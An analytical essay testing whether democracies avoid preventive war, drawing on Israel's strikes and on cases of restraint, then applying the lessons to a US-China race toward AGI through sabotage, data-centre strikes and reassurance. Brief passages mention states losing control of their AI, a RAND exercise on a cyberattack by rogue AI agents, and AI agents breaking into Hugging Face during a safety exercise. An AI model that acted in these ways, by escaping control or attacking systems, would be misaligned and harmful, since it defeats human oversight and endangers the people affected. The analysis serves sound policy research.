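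Schweller wrote in 1992, so the attacks of 2007, 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test of any condition he laid down than those of 1956, 1981 and 1982, which he knew about. There is also some reason to distrust exceptions in general, since *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that people repress the history of preventive war partly because they do not want to sully democracies with it.

### A small state among enemies

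Israel covers about 21,200 square kilometres, roughly the area of Massachusetts (Cohen-Almagor and Guiora 2020, *Israel's Democracy and Security*). Jewish Virtual Library attributes Israel's emphasis on striking first to the cost of keeping its reservists mobilised.

That reasoning fits 1967, when Egyptian troops were on the border. It does not fit the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, because neither Iraq nor Syria had mobilised against Israel, nor does it fit Iran, which is about 1,000 kilometres away. A different argument about Israel's size fits these cases better. A few nuclear bombs could kill a large share of Israel's population, so its leaders have more to fear from a rival's first bomb than the leaders of a large country do.

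A state's size alone predicts little about whether it will wage preventive war. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security draws the opposite lesson from small size, advising small states to be restrained and modest in their political aims. That is advice rather than a finding, but many small democracies have lived beside larger rivals without attacking them, as Finland did beside the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

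The refusal of Israel's neighbours to accept its right to exist is a better candidate for what caused its preventive attacks. Egypt in 1956, Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 all refused to recognise Israel, and Israel has never gone to war with a state that had recognised it. However, the cause would have to be the particular rival's refusal, rather than hostility across the region. The Hoover Institution describes how Israel gradually won recognition in the region as a permanent and legitimate country. If general hostility had caused the attacks, they should have become smaller as recognition spread, but the largest came in 2025 and 2026.

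South Korea is the best comparison for Israel. It has been a democracy since 1987, conscripts its young men, and relies on the United States. Each Korean government has claimed to be the only legitimate one on the peninsula. Yet South Korea did not attack when North Korea built nuclear weapons. Israel did not attack Pakistan either, which does not recognise it and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A hostile neighbour makes a preventive attack more tempting, as Levy expects for any state, but having one does not distinguish democracies that attack from those that hold back.

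### A heavily mobilised society

Schweller expected voters to resist preventive war because they have to pay for it and fight in it. Israelis do both more than the citizens of most democracies, so his reasoning suggests that a mobilised society like Israel's should be more reluctant to fight. Constant danger may accustom people to war, but that explanation replaces his theory of voters with another one.

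His point that a preventive war needs an army trained to attack is more useful. Israel has had one since the 1950s, partly because it has so little land to retreat into. But the United States has also had such forces since the Second World War, so exempting every democracy that has them would exempt the most powerful one.

Timing is another problem for the view that mobilisation explains Israel's preventive attacks. In 2011, Caverley thought Israel was becoming a more normal democracy because threats had fallen, its citizens had become more liberal and economically unequal, and its army had become more professional. If mobilisation explained the earlier attacks, preventive attacks should have become rarer. Caverley did not expect that, because in his theory accountability to voters can make a democracy more willing to fight. The attacks on Iran cannot settle the question because Israel became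 more mobilised again after October 2023, but the 2007 raid took place in the calmer period.

### Weaker opponents

Schweller himself wrote the best of the proposed limits, in a note that exempts weak opponents. He presented this exemption as consistent with Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, which explains politicians' behaviour by their pursuit of votes. The exemption predates the attacks of 2007, 2025 and 2026, does not mention Israel, and correctly predicted that the United States might attack Iraq.

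Deciding which state is weak is difficult. Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2008) describes a "huge asymmetry" in power and population between Israel and its neighbours that had not changed in sixty years. Iran has about nine times as many people as Israel, and the Correlates of War index of national power rates it well above Israel. By that measure, Israel attacked a stronger state in 2025 and again in 2026, and even the narrower claim is false.

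Expected losses are a better measure, because Schweller's argument depends on the burden that voters expect to bear. In June 2025 Israel had good reason to think it could hit Iran much harder than Iran could hit back. But anyone who defends Schweller's claim with this measure has to use it for every case. Walker used the index to decide which rivals were gaining on the United States, so his finding that Schweller's model worked well after 1945 depends on the same index under which Iran counts as a strong opponent.

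An opponent's strength should be judged by what leaders knew before the war. Egypt's quick defeat in 1956 makes it look weak, but Ben-Gurion would not fight it without French and British help.

### What Washington allowed

Israel's dependence on the United States should make it more cautious, so it is a poor explanation for the attacks Israel made. It does make the cases where Israel did not attack harder to interpret.

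Bass compares four occasions on which an Israeli prime minister had to decide what to tell the Americans. In 1956 Israel told Eisenhower nothing, and he was so angry that the relationship seemed at risk. He pressed Israel to withdraw from Sinai, and by March 1957 it had. In 1967 Israel waited through weeks of fruitless diplomacy because Lyndon Johnson, with the Vietnam War escalating, feared the United States would have to intervene. The Osirak raid surprised Reagan.

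In 2007 Israel consulted the Bush administration at length about al-Kibar. Vice President Cheney wanted a strike, but the national security adviser, defence secretary and secretary of state opposed one. Israel attacked anyway, and Bass thinks Washington reacted calmly because Israel had consulted it.

American opposition delayed one of these attacks and stopped none. But the United States opposed an Israeli strike on Iran between 2010 and 2012, and it reportedly blocked one in October 2026. An autocracy that relied on the United States would have faced the same pressure. When Israel holds back, the reason may therefore be American pressure rather than Israeli voters, as Schweller would argue.

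An ally can also make an attack easier. France supplied jets and pilots in 1956, and American bombers struck the plant at Fordow in 2025. We should therefore expect dependence to make Israel more cautious if its ally objects and bolder if its ally helps, so this behavior is evidence of what the ally wants and only weak evidence about democracy.

### Whether Israel is a liberal democracy

Israel's rating has slipped, but most indices still count it as a democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, classed Israel as "Free" in its 2025 report, with 73 points out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index for 2024 called it a "flawed democracy", the same category as the United States. In its 2024 report, the V-Dem Institute in Sweden moved Israel out of the liberal democracy category for the first time in over fifty years. It reclassified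 Israel as an electoral democracy, a category for states with free elections but weaker checks on the government.

V-Dem stopped classifying Israel as a liberal democracy after the attacks of 1956, 1981 and 2007, so the change is no reason to exclude them from the test. The two attacks on Iran, which are the strongest evidence against Schweller, came after the change. A defender could say that Israel was no longer a liberal democracy by then, but the restraint in Schweller's theory comes from leaders' fear of losing elections, and Israel's governing coalition could still lose its majority, as it did in October 2026.

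Israel's rule over the West Bank is the more serious objection. Cohen-Almagor and Guiora put the Palestinian population there at about 2.5 million. Israeli law does not apply in the territory, and these Palestinians cannot vote for the government whose military controls them. The objection does not affect the Sinai case, because Israel occupied the West Bank only in 1967. Even after 1967, Israel passes Michael Doyle's test, because far more than 30 percent of the men under its rule can vote.

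A stricter test of democracy would weaken Schweller's argument more than it would help it. In 1936 Britain ruled India and France ruled Algeria, and French women could not vote until after the Liberation. If ruling people without votes disqualifies a state as a democracy, the Rhineland crisis is no longer a case of democracies refusing to fight.

### Democracies that held back

If democracy is what normally prevents preventive attacks, it should explain why other democracies left rival nuclear programmes alone.

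In July 1963 Kennedy had Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, sound out Khrushchev about stopping China from getting a bomb. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials then examined air strikes and sabotage, according to William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's study of the declassified record. A State Department planner argued in April 1964 that an attack would delay the Chinese programme by a few years at best, that the Americans might not have found all the sites, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political cost. That September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an "unprovoked" attack, though they were willing to consider attacking if war with China began for other reasons. China tested its bomb on 16 October, less than three weeks before the American election.

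The word "unprovoked" gives Schweller some support because it suggests that officials disliked the idea of starting a war. But they also expected the power shift to be small and thought a strike might fail, and either reason would have been enough to deter a dictator.

In 1994 the Pentagon was confident that it could destroy North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but officials feared the war that might follow. Military planners expected about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months, and the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, later said that he had told Clinton he opposed a strike. A visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter then opened the way to a negotiated freeze.

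Nine years later the United States invaded Iraq. *Offense, defense, and preventive attack after World War II*, a dissertation, examines why the United States attacked Iraq but only considered attacking North Korea, and why Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 and won so quickly without overwhelming strength. It builds on offence–defence theory, which holds that war is likelier when attacking is easier than defending. Whether or not that theory is right, the United States was a democracy both times, so its form of government cannot explain why it attacked Iraq and not North Korea.

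India's case is less well documented. After the Osirak raid, Indian officers studied a similar attack on Kahuta, where Pakistan was enriching uranium. Journalists and retired officers have written that Indira Gandhi considered attacking more than once before her death in 1984. Most accounts attribute her restraint to fear that Pakistan would bomb India's reactors at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, and that a full war would follow. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, which suggests that both took the danger seriously.

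The Soviet Union, a dictatorship, also held back. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, its officials asked foreign governments, including the American one, how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but it never carried one out.

| Case | Retaliation the attacker expected | Doubt that a strike would work | Objections at home | Attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Moderate, mainly in Asia | High | Officials disliked an unprovoked attack | No |
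| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | High | Moderate | No voters to object | No |
| India and Pakistan, early 1980s | High, against its own reactors | Moderate | Few on record | No |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Very high | Low for the reactor | Mostly about casualties | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Low | Low | Intelligence chiefs and the opposition leader | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Low | Low | None, since the public did not know | Yes |

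Expected retaliation distinguishes the attacks from the cases of restraint much better than democracy does. The American decision on China also depended on doubt about what a strike would achieve. Six cases are too few to prove this, and retaliation is easy to call unlikely once it has failed to happen.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics seem to contradict this, since they found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states. But they counted plans together with attacks, and that prospect could deter governments mainly after they have drawn up a plan, which is when Clinton and Gandhi stopped.

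These cases cannot rule out one part of Schweller's argument, that fear of retaliation weighs more on elected leaders than on dictators. But they give no support to the idea that democracies are reluctant to attack preventively. Israel has bombed a rival's nuclear programme outside a war already under way at least three times, and no dictatorship is known to have done so.

### Scoring Israel's attacks

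Two of the scores below need explanation, starting with the motive in 1956. A review in Middle East Quarterly reports that the historian Mordechai Bar-On traces the war to the Czech arms deal, citing the views of Ben-Gurion and even Sharett, whereas Laron stresses domestic troubles. Quillette distinguishes 1956, as a war meant to rearrange the region, from the attacks of 1981, 2007 and 2025, as chances to destroy nuclear programmes. The score does not depend on whether Egypt was really about to become much stronger, because Schweller accepted that a power shift could be "real or imagined".

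The other is the opponent's strength, which the table judges by the harm Israel expected to suffer.

| Attack | Israel struck first | Prevention was the main motive | War threshold passed | Opponent of comparable strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, 1956 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes alone, no once Britain and France joined |
| Egypt, 1967 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
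| Lebanon, 1982 | Yes | No | Yes, counting Syrian troops | No |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Iran, 2026 | Yes | Most likely | Yes | No |

Schweller's widest claim, that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, fails if a single attack passes the first three tests. The 2026 war most likely does, and the 1956 war may. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance that prevention was Israel's main motive is 60 percent for 2026 and 30 percent for 1956. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it was the main motive at least once is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 percent. A defender of the claim has to show that every suspected case fails at least one of the tests, and the Iraq war is another such case.

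Israel's record doesn't refute the version of the claim limited to opponents of comparable strength, because no attack passes all four tests. The 1956 attack came closest. If Israel had attacked Egypt alone that year, as Dayan wanted, and mainly out of fear of the Czech weapons, even this version would be false. In 1967 Israel did attack an opponent of comparable strength, but it mainly feared an army that was already in Sinai.

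Israel has never been a great power, so its attacks are not evidence for or against the version of the claim that covers only great powers. That version has to be tested on states like the United States, which has come closest to preventive war in Iraq and Iran, both much weaker countries.

Schweller's moral argument fits Israel's record worst. Only the first two columns matter for testing it, since a citizen who thinks it wrong to strike first for fear of the future should object to a raid as well as to a war. The attacks of 1981, 2007 and June 2025 all meet both criteria, and the Israeli public did not punish its leaders for any of them on moral grounds.

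An older, looser version of the claim fits Israel's record best. Silverstone quotes Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, as saying that democracies do not make preventive attacks "except with great difficulty". Hull died in 1955, so he could not have adjusted the claim to fit that record. Israel had such difficulty between 2010 and 2012, when its own ministers and generals resisted a strike on Iran. In 2026 the main resistance came from Washington, and only after the war had begun.

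## What follows for democracies facing a rival's AGI effort

None of the states whose nuclear programmes Israel attacked had a nuclear weapon, whereas the United States and China, the leaders in AI, both do. Some strategists still think either might sabotage or even bomb the other's AI projects, because they believe AGI could shift power further and faster than a first nuclear bomb does. No state is known to have gone to war over AGI, so the debate rests on theory, analogy and a few exercises.

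### Why AGI could create a preventive motive

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each define AGI a little differently, and most add that the system must work with some independence. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of why a government might fear a rival's progress. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They first argue that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic strength will depend less on its population and more on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it.

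They think the change could be fast because AI could take over AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. They call this an intelligence recursion, and other writers call it an intelligence explosion. The first country to achieve it might keep its lead for years or indefinitely.

They also expect new weapons. A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would let its owner dominate other states without disabling their nuclear forces. Rivals would have more to fear from an AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or from a missile defence that stopped every warhead, because their own nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack.

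A government that believed all this about AGI would have every one of Levy's reasons for preventive war and face the commitment problem in its worst form.

Hendrycks and his co-authors add a fear that has no close parallel in Israel's record, that a state might lose control of its own AI and endanger everyone. An attack to prevent that would not be preventive in Levy's sense, because the attacker would not be acting out of fear of the rival's growing power. The fear would also apply to democratic rivals, which Schweller's model says a democracy should accommodate. Voters might find such an attack easier to accept than an ordinary preventive war, although that is a guess.

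Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In another version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead.

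Israel's raids on Osirak and al-Kibar fit that finding. Most analysts believe Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so it was protecting a regional monopoly. If the parallel holds, a democracy that wins the race to AGI may be more tempted to attack than one that is losing it.

### How large the shift would be

James Fearon, one of the theorists who modelled the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them, so he does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

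The target could also respond while the attacker prepared, by adding decoys or by hiding weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, since a state could still smuggle a bomb into a port. Inventions also take time to turn into working weapons. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a military advantage large enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

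This is a strong argument about invasion, but the commitment problem can also arise over lesser stakes. Fearon allows that AGI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to its nuclear-armed opponent, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. Levy's account of preventive war includes threats to allies, so the United States could have a preventive motive without fearing for its own survival.

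Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief about AGI. According to the editors of the same volume, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AGI, regardless of what it can do. For now, the belief that AGI will be decisive seems weak. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but also makes them careless about the technology's other dangers. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, since convincing leaders that AGI will be powerful may help them prepare for it but may also make an attack more likely.

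### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to disable a rival's AI project if it looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of possible actions can be compared with Israel's record.

| Step on the ladder | What it would mean for an AI project | Nearest Israeli example |
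| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and files | Discovering al-Kibar |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or making chips fail | Secret sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power | No close parallel |
| Air strike | Bombing a data centre or its power station | Osirak and al-Kibar |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking or threatening other targets | Iran in 2025 and 2026 |

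They think air strikes would probably be unnecessary because AGI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. A buried project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

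Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a government that knows this will not try for a monopoly, but they do not expect the standoff to last on its own. They want states to build data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and agree not to fortify their sites. They also want inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a forbidden model.

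Secret sabotage may slow a rival's AGI project, but it is hard to see how it could deter one. Hendrycks and his co-authors count the unpredictability of AI training as an advantage of this plan, since a saboteur can hide among ordinary failures. But a government that does not know its project was sabotaged will not learn to be more cautious. Mueller's point about attribution implies that the victim would also have trouble deterring attacks, because it cannot credibly threaten to punish a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination if it cannot tell who was responsible.

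The plan also needs a red line that both sides can recognise. Nuclear deterrence had a fairly clear one, since nobody could mistake a large missile attack for something else. Whether an AI project is "destabilising" is a matter of judgement, and the same computers might be training a chatbot or designing a weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves count defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no clear boundaries or final solution.

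Other critics worry more about escalation. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a rival's AGI effort. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also say an AI race could turn into a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

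*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other.

An example with invented numbers (not Root's) shows why. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 instead of 3.

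Root finds that the possibility of decisive weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, but that dangers shared by both countries could create room for cooperation. Suppose each country's sabotage also raises the risk of a catastrophe, which makes both countries worse off by 2. A lone saboteur then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the other country sabotages, replying in kind gives −3 and holding back gives −2. Each country now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. This result depends on whether leaders believe in the shared danger, so in this respect better-informed leaders would be less likely to fight.

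### Alternatives to threatening an attack

RAND researchers have proposed a less aggressive strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM, similarly prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In terms of the worked examples, resilience reduces what a state would lose if its rival got AGI first, which weakens its reason to attack.

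*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would legalise some attacks on states developing superintelligence. According to the notes to Article XII, members could take "Protective Actions", with narrow air strikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. The members would review each action to prevent abuse.

In the RAND volume, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage draws a related distinction between threats that enforce agreed safety standards and a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely partly because there are no such standards. The distinction should matter to a democracy whose citizens think it wrong to strike first. But the Rhineland crisis is a warning against relying on it, since France and Britain did not act when Germany broke a treaty.

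### Reactors and data centres

Much of this debate assumes that a government could do to an AI project what Israel did to Osirak.

| | Reactor | AGI effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can an attacker find it? | Usually, though Syria hid one until 2007 | It can find large data centres but cannot see what they are computing |
| Does destroying it cause a delay? | Yes, often of years | Probably, but the software and knowledge survive |
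| Can the work move? | A reactor cannot, although enrichment can | Yes, if there are chips elsewhere |
| Is there a visible threshold? | Start-up | None that experts agree on |
| Who can judge the intelligence? | Spy agencies and IAEA inspectors | Mainly the companies doing the work |

It is much easier to find large data centres than to learn who is using their chips and for what. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that satellites could easily spot a huge American project in the desert. Brundage thinks governments can make informed estimates of how much computing power others have, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But one country may run a data centre in another, and Brundage doubts that outside signs alone could reveal whether the work is civilian or military.

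Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, explain why arms control has the same difficulty. Nuclear technology needs specialised plants that inspectors can observe, while civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Verifying an AI agreement would mean looking into a country's military and economic secrets. Brundage suggests that each side could account for how it used most of its chips, leaving too few unexplained to matter. This would need cooperation that a government planning an attack is unlikely to get.

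A strike on an AGI project would also destroy less of what the rival needs to continue. Israel's bombs wrecked the reactor at Osirak, and Iraq could not make plutonium there without it. Bombs on a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but a trained model is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies in several places. The researchers' methods would survive too, and Brundage notes that better methods let a country get more out of the same hardware. The delay would therefore depend on how quickly the target could replace its chips. A country under strict export controls might need years, while one with its own suppliers might need much less time.

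A rival could also move its AI work after a strike. Iraq moved to secret enrichment after Israel's 1981 strike, and the attacks on Iran made its enriched uranium harder to find. An AI project could probably scatter more easily than either nuclear program, at least until it needed a very large number of chips in one place. Brundage cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American limits on chips. A first strike might therefore leave the attacker knowing less about the project than before.

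Israel based its deadline for attacking Osirak on when the reactor would start up, but AGI has no such date. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while a few researchers say AGI has already arrived. They also describe current ways of measuring AI as imprecise and often wrong. An intelligence explosion might be the closest thing to a threshold, but they suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the work AI agents do for AI companies. A government that waited for an unmistakable sign could easily wait too long, and one that acted on a faint sign could attack a project that was years from AGI or would never reach it.

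It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. By June 2025, IAEA inspectors had measured Iran's most enriched uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, but American and Israeli officials still disagreed about whether Iran was building a bomb. No equivalent agency inspects AI projects, and much of the expertise is in companies that compete with the rival project and could gain from its destruction.

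Officials might not know whom they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a simulated committee of senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind it. A government that mistook another country's runaway AI for a deliberate attack might retaliate against a state that had not chosen to fight.

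### What carries over from Israel's attacks

Israel's record suggests that in most cases the decision to attack depends on the retaliation expected. We can adapt the earlier calculation for raids on nuclear sites to AI. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would bring about the feared power shift, *L* the loss if it did, and *d* the share of that loss that an attack would avert by delaying the project. Let *r* be the chance that the target responds with war, and *W* the harm that war would do. If the loss from the attack itself is 0.02, as in the earlier example, attacking is worthwhile when *p* is above (0.02 + *rW*)/(*dL*).

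| Attack | *L* | *d* | *r* | *W* | Pays if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air strike on a weaker state without nuclear weapons | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7% |
| The same strike, if the work can move | 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Secret sabotage of a nuclear-armed rival | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 55% |
| Air strike on a nuclear-armed rival | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | Never |
| The same strike, if AGI seems as bad as nuclear war | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 67% |

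With these invented numbers, bombing a weaker state is worthwhile even on poor evidence, unless the state can easily move its project. With the same numbers, bombing a nuclear-armed rival is worthwhile only if the attacker thinks the rival's AGI would be about as bad as a nuclear war. Fearon and Hendrycks disagree about whether it would be, so whether an attack could be rational depends partly on who is right about what AGI can do.

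The first row is closest to Israel's experience. It might apply to a smaller country that tried to build AGI or hosted data centres for a larger rival. Attacking a host country might seem safer than attacking the rival's own territory, as long as the rival did not treat it as an attack on itself. This is an inference from how Israel chose its targets, and its weak point is the assumption about how the rival would react.

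Secret sabotage is the other likely route. Voters cannot punish a government for an attack it hides from them, as Israel hid its strike on al-Kibar. American law lets a president limit notice of a covert action to eight leaders of Congress, so a democracy could sabotage a rival's AI project for years with very little debate. In such cases, restraint is more likely to come from officials, like the ministers, generals and spy chiefs who delayed an Israeli strike on Iran between 2010 and 2012, than from voters.

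An open attack would be different, but voters might still react too late to stop it. Israelis rallied behind the 2026 war, but they were under missile fire by then, so their support is a poor guide to how Americans would react to a strike on Chinese data centres. Americans did not rally behind that war. If China retaliated against American cities or bases, Americans might rally out of anger or turn on the president who had provoked the retaliation.

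Experiments on public opinion are not much help either in predicting support for an attack on a rival's AGI project. Tomz and Weeks asked people about a country six months away from a nuclear bomb, which everyone recognises as a weapon. A president would have to explain why a building full of computers was just as dangerous. Brodie's view that the public backs bold action only out of great anger or great fright seems to fit this case better than it fit Iraq, at least until an AI disaster frightens people. Voters might then demand an attack that they would earlier have rejected.

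### When the rival fears the democracy

The United States might get to AGI first, and China would then have the motive for preventive war. Schweller's model is less reassuring about this case, since it predicts that a declining non-democracy will start a preventive war or form a defensive alliance.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure a rival in that position. The rival's greatest fear would be what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive AI advantage to threaten the rival's survival as a state. They do not claim that such an advantage is possible, only that other governments may believe it is. Those governments may also not see American AI companies as separate from the American state. After the company DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military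 researchers repeatedly connected the program's abilities with American power.

Patell and Guest see two problems with a promise of restraint. First, AGI might bring gains so large that no penalty for breaking the promise would outweigh them. An aggressive government could then behave well until it had its advantage. Second, governments change. A president may sincerely promise restraint, but his successor may not feel bound by it, and even the same president may want different things once he has much more power.

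Democracy makes this second problem worse in one way, because elections regularly replace the people who made the promise. Voters are supposed to offset this by punishing leaders who break their word, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do so if breaking a promise to a foreign adversary seemed to benefit the United States. Their doubt fits the Israeli evidence, since voters there rarely punished a government for striking first.

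The United States bombed Iran in 2026 while the two countries were still negotiating. Chinese officials might reasonably conclude from this that talks with Washington offer little protection, though that is a guess about how they would reason. They could also conclude that the United States attacks only states without nuclear weapons.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. The rival would attack only if it thought that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that the Americans would use it to trample others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives each of these a 50 percent chance and would attack if the combined chance were above 10 percent. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so it attacks. If the Americans can persuade it that the chance of trampling is only 25 percent, the combined chance falls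 to about 6 percent and it does not attack. But if the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage, the same reassurance lowers the combined chance only to 25 percent, and the rival still attacks.

Partial reassurance may therefore be enough, but it has to come early, before the American lead is obvious. Patell and Guest prefer measures that make trampling difficult over ones that only make it embarrassing. They discuss changing war powers, building hardware that prevents AI systems from acquiring certain abilities, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behavior. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist. They also point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war, so a democracy can choose to limit its own advantage.

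### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss these dangers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides were due to meet by November.

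In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue and that either government should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

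On 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell each other. He thought a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models have already broken into the American AI platform Hugging Face, during a safety exercise.

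A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which was the difficulty in RAND's exercise. It would do less to address fears of a power shift, because a government would learn little from an incident report about how close a rival's project is to AGI. Exchanging test methods could help more if the two sides also shared results, but Bessent did not promise that.

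Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the U.S.-China relationship allows. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That makes China less willing to accept limits. But a state that expects to catch up also has less reason to attack, as Levy and Ripsman argued about Britain in the 1930s.

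An agreement between the United States and China not to attack each other's data centres would deal with the danger more directly. India and Pakistan made such an agreement about their nuclear sites in 1988, and they exchange lists of those sites every year. The United States and China would first have to decide which data centres to list.
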